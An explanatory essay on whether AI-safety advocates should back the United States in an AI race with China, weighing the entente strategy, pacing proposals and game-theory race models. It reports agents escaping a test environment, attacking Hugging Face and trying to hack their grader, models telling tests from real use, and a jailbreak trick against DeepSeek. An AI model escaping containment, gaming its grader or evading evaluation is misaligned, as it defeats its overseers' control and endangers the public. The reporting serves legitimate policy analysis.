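# Backing the strongest state to make AI safer: the case, the record and the cost to international cooperation

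## The question and the actors

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these companies, along with many independent experts, have warned that such systems may soon pose catastrophic risks. Governments, meanwhile, have come to see the same systems as a source of national power. This has split people whose main concern is AI safety. Some want to work through the strongest state, in practice the United States, by advising its officials, supporting its lead over China and pressing for safety from the inside. Others reply that treating AI as a contest between nations speeds up development, weakens safety rules and makes it harder for Washington and Beijing to reach agreement.

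### Who builds frontier AI, and who governs it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries. The United States has three "frontier champions", as Gul (2026) calls them in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong labs.

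By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, and its current size is disputed. In October 2026, the Mexican newspaper El Financiero reported in *La IA china acorta distancias* that China was catching up fast, citing a July model from the Chinese company Moonshot that nearly matched Anthropic's best at a fraction of the cost. In late November, Tom's Hardware said in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. In December, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours put it at about six and a half months in *China's AI runs on American chips*.

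The main input is compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the global total at the end of 2025.

Private firms own most of this, but they depend on things that governments grant or withhold. Chips are the clearest case. Washington uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, and the US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on data centres that lend computing capacity to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu has pushed back its releases as a result. Energy is another. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and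 Werner, 2025) argues that Beijing could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could, if it came to think its rule depended on it. Governments are also large customers. America.gov, the new US federal portal for public services, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

President Biden required AI companies to make basic safety reports to the government, and President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump explains the American lead partly by saying that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Anyone who wants a binding safety rule for an American lab has to get it past officials who hold this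 view.

### What "safety" covers

Three harms are at stake, and they pull in different directions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts worked on, classes it as a kind of malfunction. The report also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Nobody knows how likely the worst case is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more, and a review of the evidence whose author found it hard to be very confident either way.

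Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a faction inside either gains so much power from AI that nobody else can check it. A strong state can do a lot to limit misuse by policing labs and restricting chips, but it is also an obvious candidate to hold that unchecked power. An AI system that has escaped control is a problem for everybody, whichever country built it.

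"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers use it for AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. No such AI exists yet. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever they used to write AI. The new term covers exactly the technologies that already counted as AI in federal law, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House promptly applied it to America.gov, where people ask questions about government services. So when Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", he may have meant something close to what the researchers fear or just a large and profitable industry, and listeners in Beijing cannot be sure which.

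### Leverage, time and values

"Work with the strongest state" combines three claims. People who accept one often assume the others, but each should be judged on its own evidence, and each supports working with different states.

The leverage claim is that influence matters most where the technology is. If the leading models come from American companies, and the Commerce Department can delay a lab in Beijing, then an hour spent persuading an official in Washington probably does more than an hour in Geneva. This assumes both that the state has power over AI and that the person doing the persuading has some power over the state. The figures on chips and models concern only the first assumption. On the second, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is good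 evidence that people can get things done in Washington, but it doesn't show whether those things will include safety measures.

The argument from leverage applies to any leading state, whatever its politics. An adviser in Beijing could make it about the Chinese government and Chinese labs, and if those labs took the lead, everyone else would have the same reason to work with Beijing. Khaama Press reported in *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safeguards on frontier models in September 2026, and that neither the United States nor China joined them. Safeguards that leave out the two countries where the systems come from would not achieve much, so people campaigning for a treaty need Washington as much as people who want the United States to win.

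The time claim is that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by spending those months on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since argued, in an essay that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. On this reasoning, a seven-month lead allows seven months of caution in total, shared among everything that needs it.

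Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better. This is a serious problem for the time claim, because a lead gives no time for safety work if the leader never thinks it is big enough to use. The claim is a reason to help a leader, democratic or otherwise, only if that leader will stop and do the safety work.

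The values claim is that one side's victory would be better than the other's. The fear behind it, as 80,000 Hours describes it, is that the United States slows down, China does not, and an authoritarian government ends up building the most powerful technology in history. Unlike the leverage claim, the values claim favours only some states, and it needs much more to be true. First, the victory has to last, for example because the winner gains a decisive advantage, meaning a technological edge large enough to dominate other states for good. Second, the winner has to control the AI it has built. Alex Amadori, Eva Behrens and colleagues show in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that many people who expect a decisive advantage simply assume this control. Those who expect humanity to lose control largely agree with them about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will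 become, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to steer it. If nobody can, the nationality of the lab hardly matters. Third, the winning democracy has to remain a democracy. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

The three claims also lead people to act differently. Someone who accepts only the leverage claim can go to Washington to argue for a treaty, and should leave if officials stop listening. Someone who accepts only the time claim wants the lead used for caution, and should be dismayed if it is used to go faster. Someone who accepts only the values claim might want the United States to win even if the safety work is going badly. This last position is the worrying one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might tolerate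 a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

### The main positions

Supporters of backing the strongest state want the United States and its allies to gain a lead, keep it and use it to set the terms. The most developed version is the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gets far ahead, denies rivals the key inputs and then offers them a conditional share of the benefits.

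A second camp wants to compete and agree on safety at the same time. Brundage and Werner call for a "dual-track strategy" and point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built rival arsenals while signing arms control treaties and setting up hotlines. The modern counterpart would be an incident channel, a direct line for two governments to warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. American and Chinese officials were reportedly exploring such a channel before Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping.

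Others want a binding international agreement. Proposals range from limits on development to an international regulator to a single joint research project modelled on the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Inspection and reassurance could be enough to make an agreement work if the two powers are in a trust game, where both prefer joint restraint to a joint race but each holds back only if it expects the other to. They won't be enough if either power would rather win than have both stop.

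The fourth position is to stop developing superintelligence altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law that would ban its development, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Some people fit more than one of these camps. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and also wants them to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, El Financiero reports, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to go along. The administration wants to win, and at the UN Trump compared warnings about existential risk from AI to warnings about climate change and dismissed both as exaggerated. Safety advocates who back the leading state are therefore backing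 a government that does not share their reason for doing so.

### National interest and nationalist framing

Nationalist framing here means presenting AI as a contest between nations that one's own country must win. It goes beyond the ordinary wish for one's country to do well in an important industry, which most critics of the AI race accept. Arbel and Tokson, for example, think an American lead is worth having and that a lasting one would come from chip design, data centres and power generation. They object to politicians treating a marginal benefit as an imperative.

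A practical way to tell national-interest reasoning from nationalist framing is to ask what someone would refuse to sacrifice to keep the lead in AI. A person reasoning from national interest can answer, if only vaguely. They might say that a few weeks of testing before each release is probably worth the delay, but a ten-year freeze probably isn't. Someone using nationalist framing doesn't consider the question. When Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems, he called military AI a race that speed wins and said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. Politicians in both major parties use this framing. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

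The framing is also a poor guide to policy. Advocates of chip restrictions cite the race with China, but so did David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, when he wanted to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs recounts.

There is still a serious case for the framing. If AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves, so that progress compounds and even a small lead keeps growing, then the race has something like a finish line, and losing it would matter far more than losing the market for cars. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would keep growing, because they expect diminishing returns and expect rivals to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good for the country doing it, even on purely selfish grounds. Neither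 objection settles the matter, but the must-win attitude makes sense only if both are wrong.

The race framing may also help to create the contest it describes. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can start a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel threatened and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they think it might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. Washington has not consistently acted as if it believed in the race either. It has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

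## The argument for backing the leading democratic state

Two long essays from 2024 are still the best statements of the case for a democratic lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June, treated superintelligence as a matter of national security and argued that America had to reach it first and handle it well. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October, is mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty, but in a short section on war and democracy Amodei proposed the entente strategy.

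Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition then uses its lead, which might be only temporary, to build military superiority. It also offers a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to make bombs with it. Eventually even the worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and take the benefits than to fight a stronger opponent.

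Both men stand to gain if governments believe them. Amodei runs an AI company, and Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund that bets on AI. Their argument should still be judged on its merits. They argue that powerful AI is coming soon and that whoever has it first may be able to dominate everyone else. If one side holds back, they say, the other takes the lead, and a democracy would do better things with that lead than a dictatorship. They also expect a lead to give the democracy time for safety work and then allow it to secure a settlement that rivals would otherwise refuse.

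### Powerful AI is coming soon

Aschenbrenner got his date by extrapolating past growth. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making that power about three times as effective each year. This growth had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by around 2027, producing AI that could do an AI researcher's job. Companies could then run enormous numbers of these AI researchers at once, and might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year. Amodei pictured "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

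This part of the argument has held up well. In August 2026 Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and several co-authors wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI was already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. They wrote that its abilities were doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Amodei's earliest date was probably a little too early. His company now expects AI of this kind by 2028.

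Fist and colleagues think there is evidence that AI research could be fully automated, but they are less sure how much this would speed up progress. The claim about domination depends on the size of that speedup.

### Whoever has it first may dominate the rest

In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with technology decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, perhaps even enough to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Amodei wrote in an essay of June 2026 that a country three years behind in AI could be like "an army of medieval swordsmen" facing US Marines from the Second World War.

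America's lead is a matter of months, not the three years in Amodei's comparison. Even the lead that Anthropic hopes for is shorter than three years. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, the company says that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Supporters can answer that a month of lead will soon be worth much more than it is now. If AI researchers fit ten years of progress into one, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. That is a good answer, but it makes the claim depend on a speed-up that Fist and colleagues are unsure about. It also faces Arbel and Tokson's objection that rivals catch up once their own systems start improving themselves, so the gap would close again unless the leader did something irreversible first.

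Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of such a race would get a decisive advantage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across the board.) One reason for doubt is that wars take more than software. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones. Someone has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment, and a country that is behind on models can be ahead on several of these.

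Cyberattacks are different because the software itself is the weapon. Anthropic's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. A lead of a few months would clearly matter in that case. But the example is much weaker evidence that a lead would bring lasting domination, since the model also helped defenders fix flaws.

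Anthropic has become more careful about the language of victory. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy for the company, told a Senate committee in written testimony that American leadership may depend on "our ability to win the AI frontier" (Chhabra 2025). By May 2026 the company was warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that the competition will be a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, falling behind is bad but not final, and a country should accept far less risk to avoid it than to avoid a permanent defeat, though Anthropic does not draw this conclusion.

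Even if a decisive advantage is possible, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the fear of a rival getting one is as good a reason for cooperation, or for carefully designed deterrence, as it is for racing. They also expect racing to make nuclear war more likely. A government that thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless has a reason to act before they do, so the more convincingly Washington argues that AI will be decisive, the more threatening it looks to its rivals. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

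### If one side holds back, the other takes the lead

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was a fantasy. He argued that two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good, so each would be tempted to break out of the treaty. Amodei was nearly as pessimistic in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain it at all (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

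"Holding back" can mean anything from stopping altogether to waiting a few months before a release, and the difference matters a great deal here. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, is the most careful attempt to work it out. Its starting point is that Chinese labs gain a lot from being second. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy efficiency tricks that American labs have already proved, and use the same training environments at lower cost. The analysis calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. It puts China six or seven months behind with drafting, and 13 or 14 months behind without it.

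The article then describes two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits labs' work, for example by capping the compute they use or restricting the use of AI to automate research. The United States would lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up compute sets a lab back less than it seems to. For example, if a step takes ten times the compute, a lab that gives up half its compute falls back by less than a third of a step.

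In the other, labs keep building but wait longer before releasing each new model. If drafting gains Chinese labs about six months and American labs delay release by an extra six months, Chinese labs have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model, so the gap might stay the same or grow.

These estimates would fail if a Chinese lab got good enough at automated research that it no longer needed a leader to follow. Still, they support a weaker claim than supporters usually make. A long halt by the United States alone would probably give China the lead, but a slowdown of a few months probably wouldn't, particularly while China is short of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar view about safety rules, on the grounds that America's advantage in compute is large and growing.

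### A democracy would use it better

The best reason to care which country builds powerful AI first is that AI could make dictatorship harder to end. Every dictator so far has needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and some of those people refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this dependence. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control minorities on a huge scale. If machines can do the whole job, nobody is left to refuse, and the repression might never end. Even people who don't admire the United States can accept this argument, because it requires only that America's courts, elections and newspapers keep working.

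A democracy could also use these AI systems against its own people, and Amodei acknowledges the risk. In the June essay he warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might reject. He wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and an end to the loophole that lets the government buy Americans' private data in bulk. He also says he worries that AI cannot safely be entrusted entirely to governments or to companies. In January he had proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he had ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

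The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified American networks through partners such as Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration service uses to track down migrants. The article concedes that this doesn't cross Amodei's lines, but suggests that his products could end up strengthening autocracy at home. Amodei was still asking for these protections in June 2026, while the lead was already being built, so anyone who backs the leading democracy now does so before it has the safeguards that would make it a safe winner.

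A democracy might also build AI more carefully. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test is strong evidence about misuse but weak evidence about loss of control, and the most alarming recent case of loss of control is American. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

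### A lead buys time, and then terms

Aschenbrenner and Amodei largely agree on the last step, that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful and a rival that can't win has a reason to negotiate. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments afraid to regulate. It expects talks with China on safety to go best when America is far ahead. Fist and colleagues also argue for extending the lead, because it would give more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

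The two uses of a lead conflict, because time the leader spends on caution reduces the lead it can bargain with. A country that is seven months ahead and slows down by six arrives at the talks one month ahead, unless its rival has slowed too. To get both benefits, it needs either a very large lead or a deal before it slows down.

Nuclear history is a mixed precedent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Atoms for Peace, the model for Amodei's carrot, began after that monopoly had ended. It drew in many countries that weren't competing with the United States, but it didn't stop the arms race, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor meant for peaceful use. A carrot of this kind seems to work better on countries outside the race than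 on the main rival.

In the June 2026 version, members of the coalition share chips with one another, deny them to outsiders, defend one another and share the benefits of AI, while each country keeps authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. But every member must reject AI-powered repression, which would require Beijing to give up much of how it governs. If Beijing believes that losing would force it to accept this condition, it has a strong reason to avoid losing.

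### The "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy on the forum LessWrong soon after Amodei published it. Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, which both sides lose as soon as either reaches the finish line. He thinks the race to superintelligence is a suicide race because companies are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, most of the argument above is irrelevant.

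Under Tegmark's alternative, each government would forbid its own companies to build AI that they can't show to be controllable. Each would do this out of self-interest, as it does when it regulates medicines, so the two governments would not need to trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, does not want to lose power to a machine. Both countries could still compete with each other on AI tools that stay under control.

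Amodei replies that safe AI is possible. He has said of his company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he believes safe AI is possible or how he would notice in time if he were wrong.

A better reply is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be one's own side. Tegmark has attributed this argument to people who want to "race to superintelligence safely". It assumes that some labs are more likely than others to lose control of what they build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful American lab would lose control one time in ten and a careless Chinese one, one time in five. Then an American win halves the danger. But if the race makes the American lab so hasty that its own odds rise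 to one in five, its win doesn't reduce the danger at all. The two sides disagree mainly about these odds. Tegmark thinks they are terrible for everyone, while Amodei thinks that care and time change them a lot.

Tegmark's plan also has a weakness, because governments ban only what they believe is dangerous, and Trump's speech to the UN made plain that he isn't persuaded of the danger. The plan would work only if both governments were convinced, while the entente strategy could in principle work if just the leading labs were convinced.

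Bauschard makes a related charge, that Amodei fears AI will escape human control and yet assumes it would obey the Chinese state. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. He can consistently worry about both outcomes.

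### Would a Chinese researcher have to back Beijing?

The argument can be tested by applying it to China. A researcher in Beijing can agree that powerful AI is near, that the winner may dominate, that China would fall further behind if it alone held back, and that a lead would give the leader time and good terms. Which state she backs then depends on which government she thinks would use the power better.

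Amodei has to answer that his argument is about the kind of government a country has, not about backing one's own country. His stated worry about China, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that it is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". A Chinese, Indian or Brazilian researcher who accepted this would have a reason to want America to win. The argument is consistent, but it depends almost entirely on the claim about democracy.

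Few people in Beijing are likely to be persuaded. Even a researcher there who doesn't think the Party is good might think that a world in which Washington can impose terms on China would be bad for Chinese people, and she could point to American writers who describe that power as the goal. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times said the aim was to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

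Under Amodei's rule, a country can slow down only by as much as it is ahead, so a country that is behind cannot slow down at all. While China is behind, that means racing flat out with no time for safety, and every month it gains leaves the United States one month less for caution. Someone in China whose main fear is loss of control should therefore probably not want China to catch up on these terms, and might do better to work on getting both governments to slow down.

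### What Amodei changed in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too simple to learn much from, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

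He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they can check its safety practices during and after training. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with the government's help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

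Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right," according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Trump rejected the idea within days.

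The agreement was more limited than it appeared. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Delaying releases would protect the public from a dangerous product and, on ChinaTalk's estimates, might not reduce America's lead, but it would do nothing about AI that improves itself inside the lab.

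Much of the 2024 strategy survives. Amodei still wants to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and still fears that a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", a phrase quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. But he has dropped the instruction to scale up quickly, which in 2024 was one of the coalition's main tools. The lead was then meant to produce military superiority and later a bargain, whereas in September 2026 he wanted it mainly for "breathing room", so that democracies could go slower without being overtaken. He also asked for some coordination with authoritarian governments during the contest. Under the entente strategy, they would accept the coalition's terms after falling hopelessly behind.

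America can slow down and widen its lead at the same time if China slows down more, although the New Indian Express objects that it can't. Both the chip controls and the loss of fresh American models to copy might slow China more. The harder problem is that Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but by his own rule America can use only the six or seven months that it is ahead. Cutting off Chinese labs from everything they get by following American ones might stretch this to 13 or 14 months. Any time beyond that has to come from an agreement with the Chinese government, whose chip supply he wants to cut off.

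Amodei published a second essay on 30 November proposing principles for a US law. One is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If these waits did not slow Chinese labs, two of 90 days would use up nearly the whole American lead. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is a rare case of a leading lab delaying its work for safety, but it involves only one company, and the delay could have helped OpenAI as easily as a Chinese lab.

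He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the first reason concerns China. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, and suspects that he would not.

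## What a lead over rivals buys

Amodei's rule that a country can slow down only by as much as it is ahead has a counterpart in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have built game-theory models of AI races since 2013, and in most of them a lead reduces what the leader risks by being cautious. But a lead also changes what the side that is behind chooses to do, sometimes for the worse.

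### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

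Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader takes full precautions, a safety level of 1, the second team can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. The second team values a rival's victory at nothing, so it would much prefer a nearly 70% chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.3. The second team would then have to drop every precaution to get in front, and would gain nothing by doing so. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow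 a safety level of 0.6.

A lead therefore improves safety, but the greater the enmity between rivals, the larger the lead needed for the same level of safety. If a campaign to widen America's lead by a third also makes each government a third more afraid of the other's victory, it does not improve safety.

Under the formulas, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, two teams that can see each other's capabilities cause a disaster about 42% of the time. With five teams the figure is 67%, because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. With two teams and half the enmity, it is 23%.

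With the same two bitter rivals, the risk surprisingly falls to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, and it then wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also gamble if they are close in capability.

### Misjudged gaps and frustrated laggards

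This result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model for two states and allowed for luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage makes victory nearly certain. Open knowledge is dangerous in a very decisive race between bitter rivals, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but it is safer than secrecy in a less decisive one. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain less from cutting corners, since luck may decide the result anyway. In the case they plot, secrecy becomes safer once an advantage equal to a tenth of the score a state gives up by taking full precautions brings more than about a 65% chance of winning.

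Their best historical example is the missile race, which shows that a state can race hard against a rival's lead that doesn't exist. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them by 1959. The United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. However, the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how many corners it cuts. Washington and Beijing could also misjudge who leads in AI and by how much, since published estimates of the American lead differ by several months.

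In these models the leader usually gets safer as its lead grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes an exception. In its model, states learn more about a dangerous technology over time and decide when to use it. A laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or too weak to have much chance of getting ahead. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The most dangerous lead may therefore be a middling one, large enough to frighten the rival but too small to discourage it. The model can't show whether a lead of seven or twelve months is of that kind.

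### Four ways the contest can go

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the bitterest enemy, which is a strange assumption to make about human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption in a model of two states, and its conclusions depend mainly on that change. Two of its authors work for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

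In the model, each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus W, the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe both sides lose C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which has no upper limit. The capability gap between the two states sets how likely the leader is to win when both race or both pause. A final variable represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it. The greater the uncertainty, the more luck matters and the less a state gains by racing.

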